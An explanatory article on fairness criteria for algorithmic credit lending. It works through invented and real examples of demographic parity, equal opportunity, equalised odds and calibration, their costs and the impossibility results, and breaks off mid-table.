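# Algorithmic Fairness in Credit Lending: Error-Rate Criteria, Feedback Effects and Disparate-Impact Law

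## How does an automated lender decide who gets a loan?

Algorithmic fairness in credit lending is the study of how statistical models divide loans among groups, such as women and men or Black and white applicants, and how to tell when the division is unfair. The models estimate how likely each applicant is to repay, and lenders use the estimates to approve or refuse loans. Computer scientists have proposed numerical criteria for judging the results, many of which compare a lender's error rates across groups. Lawyers took up the problem earlier, and in the United States the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending. For decades, courts and regulators interpreted the act to cover disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice burdens a protected group disproportionately without adequate justification. This lasted until a 2026 federal rule removed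 the doctrine from the main credit regulation.

Lending by formula is fairly recent. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) recounts that in the 1950s and 1960s, individual loan officers judged who was creditworthy, and some lenders would not give a single woman a mortgage unless a man co-signed. Numerical methods existed, but few lenders used them systematically. More than 100 banks and credit unions now use models from Upstart, an online marketplace. In the third quarter of 2025, 91% of the loans Upstart enabled required no human intervention from the company, according to *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* (PYMNTS).

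### From past loans to a score

A lender begins with records of earlier loans, which show what it knew when each person applied (income, existing debts, payment history) and what happened afterwards. Someone has to decide what counts as default, because it has no natural definition. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), a paper behind much of the later work on fair lending, counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months. By that definition, about 18% of people with a credit score of 620 default, but the chance that someone with that score defaults on a particular new loan is nearer 2%. Kumar and colleagues stress that such definitions are subjective, and that a lender may have to defend them if someone challenges the model in court.

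Once the definition is fixed, a statistical procedure searches the records for the combination of features that best predicts repayment. Banks have traditionally used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Newer online lenders are more likely to experiment with methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and can pick up more complex patterns. Both approaches produce a scoring function. In the notation of *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), this function takes an applicant's features x and returns the predicted probability of repayment, a number between 0 and 1.

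Commercial credit scores commonly run from 300 to 850, and a higher score means that repayment is more likely. To turn a score into a probability, a lender can sort past borrowers into score intervals and calculate the share in each interval who repaid. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the main version of Regulation B, the regulation that implements ECOA, suggests a similar calculation for checking whether a model still works. In its official *Comment for 1002.2*, it suggests that lenders calculate the delinquency rate for each score interval and check whether recent applicants have come to differ from the population on which they validated the model.

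Regulation B defines a sound scoring system. Under the Federal Reserve's parallel text, *§ 202.2 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. Its developers must have built it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests and validated it by accepted statistical methods, and the lender must revalidate it periodically. A lender may buy a system or build one from several lenders' pooled data, but must validate it on its own borrowers once it has enough of them.

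One weakness is in the records, since a lender knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) points out that lenders often estimate credit models on accepted applicants alone and then apply them to all applicants.

### From a score to a decision

To turn credit scores into decisions, the lender picks a threshold and approves only applicants who score at or above it. A lender that cares only about profit can calculate the threshold from its gain on a repaid loan and its loss on a defaulted one.

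Call the gain G, the loss L and the applicant's repayment probability p. The expected profit on the loan is

p × G − (1 − p) × L.

Lending is worthwhile when this is at least zero. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (G + L) ≥ L, and so

p ≥ L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even point. If a repaid loan earns 10 and a default loses 40, the break-even point is 40 / 50, or 0.8. The lender therefore needs at least four repaid loans to cover each default.

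A lender normally loses much more on a default than it gains on a repaid loan, because it puts up the whole loan and earns only the interest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models a simplified bank that loses the entire loan when a borrower defaults. If the borrower repays with probability p, a loan of size s at interest rate z has an expected profit of p × z × s − (1 − p) × s. The bank breaks even when p is 1 / (1 + z), whatever the size of the loan. This break-even point is 0.8 at 25% interest, as with a loan of 40 that earns 10, and about 0.91 at 10% interest, so lending at a lower rate requires safer borrowers. A real bank usually recovers part of a defaulted loan, which lowers its break-even point.

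*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a more general version with a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome, so the lender can also count the cost of refusing someone who would have repaid. The break-even point has the same form as the one above. Its numerator is the extra cost of accepting a defaulter rather than refusing one, and its denominator is that amount plus the extra cost of refusing a repayer rather than accepting one. If these extra costs are 40 and 10, the break-even point is again 0.8.

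This result, adapted from earlier work by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, implies that the best threshold depends on the costs and on how the score relates to repayment, but not on how many applicants have each score. If a thousand more low-scoring people apply tomorrow, the lender has no reason to change the threshold.

A break-even probability of 0.8 seems realistic. Hardt and colleagues set their lender's break-even point at a score of 620, a common cut-off for loans at the best rates. At that score, 82% of people avoid default on every account, so a wrongly approved loan must cost this lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a wrongly refused one, which is close to the ratio of four to one.

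### Right and wrong decisions

The lender approves or refuses each applicant, and each applicant would or would not repay, so there are four possible results. An approved applicant who repays is a true positive, and an approved applicant who defaults is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and a refused applicant who would have defaulted is a true negative. Kumar and colleagues reverse these labels, using "false positive" for a qualified applicant whom the lender refuses.

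Counting these results within a group gives the rates that most of the debate is about. The approval rate, or selection rate, is the share of all the group's applicants who get an offer. The true positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would repay. If it is 60%, the lender rejects four in ten of them. The false positive rate is the share approved among applicants who would default. Precision is the share of approved applicants who repay.

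Precision and the true positive rate have the same numerator, the number of approved applicants who repay. Precision divides it by the number of applicants approved, while the true positive rate divides it by the number who would repay if approved. A lender can calculate precision from its own records but not the true positive rate, because that requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The true positive rate is more relevant to creditworthy applicants, however, because it measures how often people like them are approved.

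The base rate is the share of a group that would repay if everyone in it received a loan. It depends on the group and on how default is defined, but not on the lender's threshold.

### Groups with different scores

In US law, ECOA protects credit applicants from discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (if they are old enough to make a contract), according to the text on the Department of Justice's page *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. The Act also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have in good faith exercised their rights under consumer credit law. The Code of Federal Regulations lists all these grounds together. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. Age is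 the only protected characteristic that a scoring model may use as a variable, and only if the model treats applicants aged 62 and over at least as well as younger ones.

Average credit scores differ by race even when the model leaves race out. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people and found average scores in 2020 of 719 for white, 670 for Hispanic and 621 for Black people. They trace the gaps mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, most commonly on bills such as phone and electricity, and estimate that differences in income and wealth explain at most 10–35% of the gaps in those missed payments. Childhood surroundings explain at least half of the variation between hometowns, and more tentative evidence suggests they also explain some of the differences by race and parental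 income.

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, whom a model sorts into four score bands. As before, the lender earns 10 on each repaid loan and loses 40 on each default.

| Score band | Repayment probability | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.95 | 7.5 | 100 | 400 |
| Second | 0.85 | 2.5 | 200 | 300 |
| Third | 0.70 | −5 | 300 | 200 |
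| Bottom | 0.40 | −20 | 400 | 100 |

Within each band, people in groups A and B have the same probability of repaying, such as 0.85 in the second band. Only the number of people in each band differs between the groups. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) uses the same kind of lending model, with a fixed profit, a fixed loss, one link between score and success, and a separate distribution of scores for each group.

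The example assumes that a given score means the same risk for everyone, so that any unevenness in the results cannot come from an inaccurate score. Real scores do not quite meet this assumption. Bakker and colleagues looked at people aged 35 to 42 with a score of exactly 650 and found that 61% of the Black individuals fell seriously behind on a payment in the next four years, compared with 47% of the white and 39% of the Asian individuals.

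With break-even at 0.8, the lender approves the top two bands and refuses the rest. This cut-off earns 5,000, more than any other. Lending to the top band alone earns 3,750, and lending to the top three earns 2,500.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if given a loan (base rate) | 635 of 1,000 (63.5%) | 815 of 1,000 (81.5%) |
| Approval rate | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
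| True positive rate | 265 of 635 (41.7%) | 635 of 815 (77.9%) |
| False positive rate | 35 of 365 (9.6%) | 65 of 185 (35.1%) |
| Precision | 265 of 300 (88.3%) | 635 of 700 (90.7%) |
| Profit | 1,250 | 3,750 |

To the bank, the two groups look similar. About nine in ten borrowers in each group repay, and precision is slightly higher for B. The gap in approval rates is large, but some gap is expected when fewer people in A would repay.

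The error rates are harder to wave away, because they compare like with like, at least as far as repayment goes. Among people who would repay, members of B get a loan nearly twice as often as members of A. People who would default are also far likelier to get a loan if they belong to B, by a factor of more than three. (Whether that counts as a favour is debatable, since a loan that someone cannot repay tends to hurt them too.)

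Moving the threshold changes the size of these gaps without removing them. If the lender approved only the top band, the true positive rates would be 15.0% in A and 46.6% in B, a gap of about 32 percentage points. At the profit-maximising threshold, the gap is 36 points. Adding the third band narrows it to 20 points, with rates of 74.8% and 95.1%, but widens the gap in false positive rates from 26 points to 33. The score is the same in all three cases. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* makes the general point that a model may look more or less fair as the threshold moves, so any test of the decisions tests both the model and the threshold.

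The pattern also appears in real data. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 credit scores from 2003, taken from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). When they applied a cut-off of 620 to everyone, Black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who would not default.

In the example, the lender made no obvious mistake. It ignored group membership, held everyone to the same threshold and used a score that was accurate for both groups. Yet among people who would have repaid, those in A had a 58% chance of being refused, compared with 22% for those in B.

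## What do equal opportunity and the other group criteria require?

In the example, group A has a lower approval rate than group B (30% against 70%) and a lower true positive rate (41.7% against 77.9%). Anyone who finds this unfair has to say which gap should close, because closing one can leave another open or even reverse it. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalised odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

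### The definitions and the reasons behind them

Let D = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant, and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay (Y = 0 is default). P(D = 1 | A) is the probability of approval given that the applicant belongs to group A. Demographic parity requires

P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).

The formula does not include repayment, so a lender can check the criterion from its decisions alone. In *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a staff discussion paper from the French banking and insurance supervisor, Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026) trace the moral case for the criterion to the assumption that present inequalities result from history rather than intrinsic differences. On that view, a lender that relies only on the credit file passes an old injustice on to the next generation of borrowers.

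Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity, building on earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender can meet the criterion by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. This can happen without ill will if the lender has few records for one group. Second, the criterion rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. Chhun and colleagues give an example with two groups of 100 applicants, where 80 would repay in one group and 50 in the other. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those applicants and so violate demographic parity. If it approves 60 from each group instead, it turns away 20 people who would have repaid and lends to 10 who will default.

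Those ten borrowers may not benefit from their loans. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, argue that a default can hurt a client more than a refusal, since it brings debt and makes later borrowing harder. Equal approval rates could then widen the financial gap they were supposed to narrow.

Equal opportunity brings repayment into the formula:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B).

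The reason that Hardt and colleagues give is simple. People who pay back their loans should have an equal chance of getting one in the first place. The criterion places no limit on how the lender treats people who will default, and it allows approval rates to differ. Equalised odds extends the requirement to defaulters:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

Under this rule, group membership may be related to the decision only through repayment. A model that predicts well for the majority but little better than chance for a minority violates the rule, even if its overall accuracy is high.

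Kozodoi and colleagues favour equalised odds for credit because both kinds of error hurt applicants. A wrongful refusal denies someone an opportunity, and a wrongful approval leaves someone with a debt they cannot repay. They consider the criterion a poor fit for university admissions, where every applicant wants to be admitted. Chhun and colleagues consider how to weigh the two harms, asking whether it is more acceptable to refuse creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group more often, or to lend more often to people in that group who will default. They answer that it depends on how one assesses the benefits and risks, which a formula cannot determine.

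Much of the literature groups these criteria into families with other names. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) follow a standard scheme that puts demographic parity in a family called independence, and equal opportunity and equalised odds in one called separation. A third family, sufficiency, compares how reliable the decisions are in each group and includes calibration, which the next section covers. They also point out that many credit decisions have more than two possible outcomes, since a lender may sort people into several tiers. Demographic parity and equalised odds extend to such decisions, but Grazioso and colleagues class equal opportunity as impossible to generalise.

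All the criteria in this section use only the decision or score, the outcome and the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" and proved that they cannot distinguish between two scenarios constructed for the purpose. In one, the best score combines an applicant's financial record with a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score is the applicant's wealth, which differs between groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. The first looks like profiling and the second much less so. But score, group and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so any oblivious test must give the same result for the two scores. Both violate equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues conclude that a violation is a reason to investigate but does not prove unfairness, and that passing the test does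 not prove fairness.

### From a score to fair thresholds

Hardt and colleagues also showed how to meet the criteria without retraining the model. Their method, a form of post-processing, adjusts the decisions after the model has produced its scores. The lender needs past records of score, group and outcome to set it up, and each new applicant's score and group to apply it. Needing the applicant's group creates a legal problem, which a later section covers.

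The lender starts by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. Each threshold gives one point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. In the two-group example, A's curve passes through (9.6%, 41.7%) when the lender approves the top two bands and (34.2%, 74.8%) when it approves the top three. B's curve passes through (10.8%, 46.6%) for the top band alone and (35.1%, 77.9%) for the top two. A higher curve means the score separates repayers from defaulters better in that group.

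Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in both groups, which the lender can achieve with one fixed threshold per group. For any true positive rate, it can read each group's threshold off that group's curve and calculate the total profit from the pair. Profit plotted against the true positive rate has a single peak, so a simple numerical search finds the most profitable pair.

Equalised odds is harder, because the groups must have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate. Their ROC curves may meet only at the corners, where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone, or they may cross at a point that is bad for business. Hardt and colleagues solve this by assigning thresholds at random. If the lender applies a strict threshold to a random half of a group and a lenient one to the other half, the group's error rates are midway between the two thresholds'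 points on its curve. By changing the split, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between them, including points below the curve.

The lender sets two thresholds for a group. It approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability. This lets it worsen its decisions for the better-predicted group until the error rates match the other group's. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate it can give both groups is the one on the lower of their two ROC curves.

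Hardt and colleagues proved that if the original score is the best possible predictor of repayment, the adjusted rule is the best possible among all rules that meet the criterion. If the score is close to the best predictor, the adjusted rule is also close to the best such rule. Neither result guarantees that the rule performs well in absolute terms. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when the lender can no longer improve its data or its model.

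### What happens to groups A and B

The table applies each criterion to the example, with the same gains and losses per loan as before. The numbers of approvals are rounded.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rate, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 300 | 700 | 41.7%, 77.9% | 9.6%, 35.1% | 5,000 |
| Equal opportunity, cheapest version | 344 | 400 | 46.6%, 46.6% | 13.2%, 10.8% | 4,028 |
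| Equal opportunity, B unchanged | 649 | 700 | 77.9%, 77.9% | 42.4%, 35.1% | 2,512 |
| Equalised odds | 302 | 359 | 41.9%, 41.9% | 9.7%, 9.7% | 3,938 |
| Demographic parity | 400 | 400 | 52.8%, 46.6% | 17.8%, 10.8% | 3,750 |

The lender can achieve equal opportunity at the lowest cost by refusing B's entire second band, 300 people with an 85% chance of repaying, and approving about 44 more people from A's third band. Narrowing the gap in true positive rates by one percentage point costs the lender about 45 if it approves more people from A's third band, but only about 24 if it refuses people in B's second band, whose loans earn 2.5 each. The lender therefore refuses everyone in B's second band first. This lowers B's true positive rate to 46.6%, still about 5 points above A's. Refusing people in B's top band would cost about 64 per point, so the lender closes the remaining gap by approving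 more people from A's third band.

(With only four bands, the lender has to pick the 44 by lot from the 300 people in the third band. A finer score would let it use an ordinary threshold.)

Under equalised odds, group A gains about two loans and group B loses 341. The lender refuses B's second band and about 41 people chosen at random from B's top band, although everyone in that top band has a 95% chance of repaying. The random refusals bring B's error rates down to levels that the lender can match in group A.

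Under demographic parity, the lender earns the most by approving 40% of each group. Raising the rate would lose 5 on each extra loan in A and earn only 2.5 on each extra loan in B. Lowering it would save 5 on each loan withdrawn from A but give up 7.5 on each loan withdrawn from B. Among people who would repay, the gap is now reversed, with 52.8% getting a loan in A and 46.6% in B.

### Levelling down

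Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off rather than the worse-off group better off. All three criteria allow it, since a lender that refused everybody would satisfy them. The cheapest way for the lender to meet equal opportunity involves a great deal of levelling down. At maximum profit, the lender serves 900 people who repay. Under the criterion, it serves 676, because 255 repayers in B lose their loans and only 31 in A gain one.

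*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* traces the philosophical objection, which predates the algorithms, to Derek Parfit and Roger Crisp. Roughly, the objection is that less inequality is not desirable if the only way to get it is to bring the better-off down to the level of the worse-off. As a remedy, the thesis proposes setting a baseline for each group and rejecting any solution that takes the group below it.

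In the example, a floor that lets B keep all 700 of its loans requires the lender to approve all of A's third band and about 49 people from A's bottom band. The lender's profit then falls to 2,512, around half the maximum. Some of the harm also falls on A, because about 120 of its 349 additional loans end in default. Someone who dislikes levelling down therefore has to decide how much bad debt to accept in order to avoid it.

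The problem also arises in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to show adverts for opportunities such as housing more evenly across groups. The system reduced the disparities the settlement measured but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the adverts. The settlement's metrics included no minimum for total views.

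In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied a widely used version of the threshold method to loans from Lending Club, an online lender. Before the adjustment, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the ratio alone does not show how much the predictions changed. The model reached parity by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every quartile, up from under 4%, although only 20% of all borrowers defaulted. The fairness constraint does not account for all of that increase, because the software also switched to a different accuracy target at the same time. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

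### Who bears the cost of poor prediction?

Hardt and colleagues give an argument for their criteria that does not depend on the immediate results. A lender that only maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn more about a small group that its model predicts badly. The model cannot identify the group's good borrowers, so the lender refuses them, and they bear the burden of its poor predictions. A race-blind threshold does little to change this.

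Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of repayers in every group. If its score identifies repayers poorly in one group, the lender must approve more defaulters there to reach that share, and it can reduce the resulting losses by collecting better data. Equalised odds gives it a stronger incentive to do so, because an inaccurate score for one small group restricts its lending decisions in every other group.

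In the example, suppose that new data, perhaps on rent payments, let the lender split A's third band into 150 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 150 with a 50% chance. A profit-maximising lender would approve the first 150 and earn 750 more. Equal opportunity nearly doubles the value of the data, to about 1,364, because a lender bound by it can also approve 157 people in B whom it had been refusing.

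The argument is persuasive up to a point, but it assumes that the lender bears the burden, and levelling down shifts much of it to the applicants who are refused. The cheapest version of equal opportunity costs the lender 972 in profit. Of this, 750 is profit on loans it no longer makes to B, and the people it refuses lose something too. The incentive also depends on there being useful data to collect. If two groups differ because one is poorer, and the score already captures this, a better model may do little to close the gap.

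### The cost in real credit data

The best-known estimate of what the criteria cost is still from Hardt and colleagues (2016). They grouped the people in the 2003 credit data as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, kept the lender's break-even point at 82% repayment, and calculated the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | Thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | For each race, the score at which 82% repay | 100% |
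| Race-blind | One score for everyone, at which 82% repay overall | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | One per race | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Two per race, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | One per race | 69.8% |

Ignoring race cost this lender almost nothing. Equal opportunity cost 7.2% of the maximum profit, less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalised odds cost 19.8%, because the scores predicted repayment more accurately for white people than for the other groups. The lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but under equalised odds it must classify everyone as poorly as the group whose repayment is hardest to predict. Equalised odds was also another case of levelling down, because it made lending more conservative and people who would repay found it slightly harder to get a loan whatever their race.

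The criteria rank in the same order as in the invented example, but equal opportunity costs much less here (7% of profit rather than 19%). One likely reason is that groups A and B in the example are the same size, while white people were the majority in the 2003 data, and adjusting the thresholds of smaller groups affects fewer loans.

These percentages do not describe any real lender's accounts. The data contain no loan sizes, interest rates or recoveries, and they cover people with credit files rather than people who applied for a particular loan. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account rather than on one new loan, partly because this made the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds easier to see. The shares of profit also change with the assumed break-even point. The data include only scores, outcomes and race, so they cannot show why the scores differ. Researchers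 still use the dataset, and in 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues took both their score distributions and their repayment probabilities from it.

More recent benchmarks use newer methods but have not produced a better single figure. Narla's 2026 study covers eight evaluations, two of them in lending, and tests 21 combinations of dataset and model. The demographic parity constraint narrowed the gap between groups in approvals or other positive predictions in 9 of the 14 combinations where it had exceeded 20 percentage points. Where the gap started below 5 points, as it did in both lending datasets, the constraint widened it in three cases out of four. In a set of US government-backed agricultural loans, which Narla grouped by type of business, one model's gap grew from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Trying to impose equalised odds on the same model raised the gap in error rates from 7.3 to 17.7 points. Narla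 did not calculate the loss of accuracy for either lending dataset. A lender should therefore measure the gap before correcting it, and again on new applicants afterwards.

Weighting errors by their seriousness does not by itself remove differences between groups. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) trained a model on consumer credit data with a heavier penalty for missing a future defaulter than for refusing a good borrower. The model was not usable without this penalty, but the groups' results became similar only when the training objective also included a separate fairness term.

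Many benchmarks also rest on very little data. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) tests a new training method partly on German Credit, a standard dataset of 1,000 people. In the version that Kozodoi and colleagues used, 19% are under 25. A test set with 40% of the data would therefore include about 76 young applicants, of whom perhaps 53 would repay. Changing the decision for one of those 53 moves the group's true positive rate by almost 2 percentage points, so small differences between methods on this dataset mean very little. Larger samples from actual lenders are starting to appear. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026), for instance, compares ordinary and fairness-adjusted models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe.

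Most of this work assumes that the lender can approve as many people as it likes. Khalili, Zhang and Abroshan (2021), in *Fair Sequential Selection Using Supervised Learning Models*, give an example with limited places. If 100 qualified people compete for three places and 90 belong to one group, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity will probably give all three to that group. They note that credit cards have no such limit, but a small lender with a fixed budget might. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested a system with a single threshold for all groups and a hard cap on how many people it could select. In more than 80% of their configurations, the cap determined the final threshold, rather than the weight they placed on fairness.

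Two somewhat older studies suggest that the cost of fairness can be low. One, by Kozodoi and colleagues, compared eight fairness methods on seven credit datasets, the largest with more than 300,000 people, and judged them by both profit and accuracy. The groups were applicants under and over 25. The study found that lenders could reduce discrimination to a reasonable level at relatively low cost, and that methods that build fairness into training offered a good balance between fairness and profit.

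Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, estimated the cost of equal opportunity using US credit bureau records from 2000 to 2021. They compared people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else, and assumed that each default cancels the profit on four repaid loans, as in the example. With a single threshold, their model approved 91% of future repayers in the better-off areas and 85% in the poorer ones. They closed the gap by lowering the threshold only in the poorer areas, so that no group's true positive rate would fall. This cost about 0.6% of simulated profit.

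The 0.6% loss of profit is far below the 7.2% in the 2003 data, even though Meursault and colleagues ruled out levelling down. They had a smaller gap to close, and they grouped people by neighbourhood income rather than race. In the poorer areas, approved repayers rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of consumers and approved defaulters from 2.3% to 4.1%. If the profit from four repaid loans covers one default, these changes should have increased profit slightly, so the 0.6% is best read as a sign that the loss was small rather than as a precise estimate.

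The study's most useful result is that the newer model, based on gradient boosting, earned more with the gap closed than a traditional logistic regression with one threshold, which left a gap of 7 percentage points. On a scale where the newer model's unconstrained profit was 1,000, they earned almost 995 and just under 990 respectively. A lender that changed both its model and its thresholds would therefore earn more and close the gap, although it would earn slightly more still by adopting the newer model and keeping the single threshold.

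## Why can a lender not meet every criterion at once?

Equal opportunity and equalised odds compare how a lender treats people in different groups, given whether they would repay. Calibration by group and equal precision compare how likely people are to repay, given their score or the lender's decision. This is closer to the lender's own question, because it knows the score and the decision but not whether the applicant will repay. When base rates differ between groups, these two criteria conflict arithmetically with the error-rate criteria, and a better model cannot remove the conflict unless it makes no mistakes.

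### Calibration and equal precision

A score S is calibrated by group if the same score means the same repayment probability in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, B), for every score s.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason to want a score to mean the same risk in every group. If a score of 650 meant a higher risk in one group than in another, a lender would have an incentive to treat people with that score differently according to their group.

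Equal precision makes a similar demand of the decision:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

A calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision. In the two-group example, the score is calibrated by construction, yet 88.3% of A's borrowers repay, compared with 90.7% of B's. Each figure is a weighted average of the repayment rates in the top band (95%) and the second band (85%). The figures differ because the top band supplies a third of A's borrowers and four-sevenths of B's.

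The cheapest way to equalise precision here is to refuse 125 of the 200 people in A's second band. This raises A's precision to 90.7% and costs the lender about 313 in profit. It also means fewer loans for A, which already had fewer than the other group.

Calibration has a different weakness, which is that a lender can use calibrated scores to exclude a group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of a bank that wants to discriminate against Black applicants. Suppose Black and white applicants in the same zip code default at similar rates, but Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with higher default rates. If the bank scores people by zip code alone and ignores their income and credit history, its scores are calibrated, and it can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants. The paper compares this to redlining, the illegal practice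 of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. The bank loses profit because it turns away people whom a fuller score would have accepted.

If the lender in the example took this to the extreme and gave everyone in A a score of 0.635 and everyone in B a score of 0.815, their base rates, both scores would be accurate on average. With break-even at 0.8, the lender would then approve all of B and none of A.

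### The identity behind the conflict

The conflict became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that this equal reliability leads to unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffend at different rates.

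The argument is short and carries over to lending. Write b for a group's base rate, T for its true positive rate, F for its false positive rate and v for precision. Out of N applicants, the lender approves T × b × N people who repay and F × (1 − b) × N who default. By the definition of precision, the ratio of defaulters to repayers among borrowers is (1 − v) / v. Therefore

F × (1 − b) / (T × b) = (1 − v) / v,

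and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

F = T × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v.

For group A, T is 0.417, b is 0.635 and v is 0.883. The right-hand side is 0.417 × 1.740 × 0.132, which equals 0.096. This matches the false positive rate of 9.6% in the earlier table.

Suppose the lender gave both groups the same precision and true positive rate. In the formula, only b / (1 − b) would still differ, at 1.74 in A and 4.41 in B, so B's false positive rate would have to be about 2.5 times A's. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 1.6.

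*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) notes two exceptions. The base rates may be equal, or the decisions may produce no false positives, in which case precision is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in every group. A lender can rarely rely on the second exception. In the example, 5% of applicants default even in the top band, so the lender could avoid false positives only by refusing everyone. The same paper suggests why the two sides in such disputes argue from different criteria. Precision matters more to the decision-maker, who bears the consequences of approvals, while error rates matter more to applicants, especially if they are deciding whether good behaviour will benefit them.

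### The same conflict without a threshold

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions, so one might hope to escape it by judging the score alone. Kleinberg and colleagues closed off that route. They consider three conditions on a score that estimates a probability:

- The score is calibrated within each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
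- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions are versions of equalised odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of repayers and x the average score of defaulters. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so b × y + (1 − b) × x = b. This can be rewritten as

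(1 − b) × x = b × (1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then b must be the same too, unless x is 0 and y is 1. That exception is perfect prediction, where every defaulter scores 0 and every repayer scores 1. In the example, repayers average 0.70 in A and 0.85 in B, and defaulters average 0.52 in A and 0.67 in B. Creditworthy people in A therefore look riskier to the lender, on average, than those in B, although every score is accurate.

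Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not ensure it. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which everyone gets the same score, the shared base rate, which meets all three conditions but is useless to a lender. They also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. These results hold however the scores are produced, so they apply to a loan officer's estimates as well as a model's.

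### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict for a related reason. A group's approval rate is b × T + (1 − b) × F. If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's leaves

(difference in base rates) × (T − F).

This is zero if the base rates are equal or if T equals F. In the second case, the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) proves this result and illustrates it with an imaginary bank that screens mortgage applications. One-third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only 10% of the young workers would.

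| Bank's rule | Approval rate, experienced and young | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
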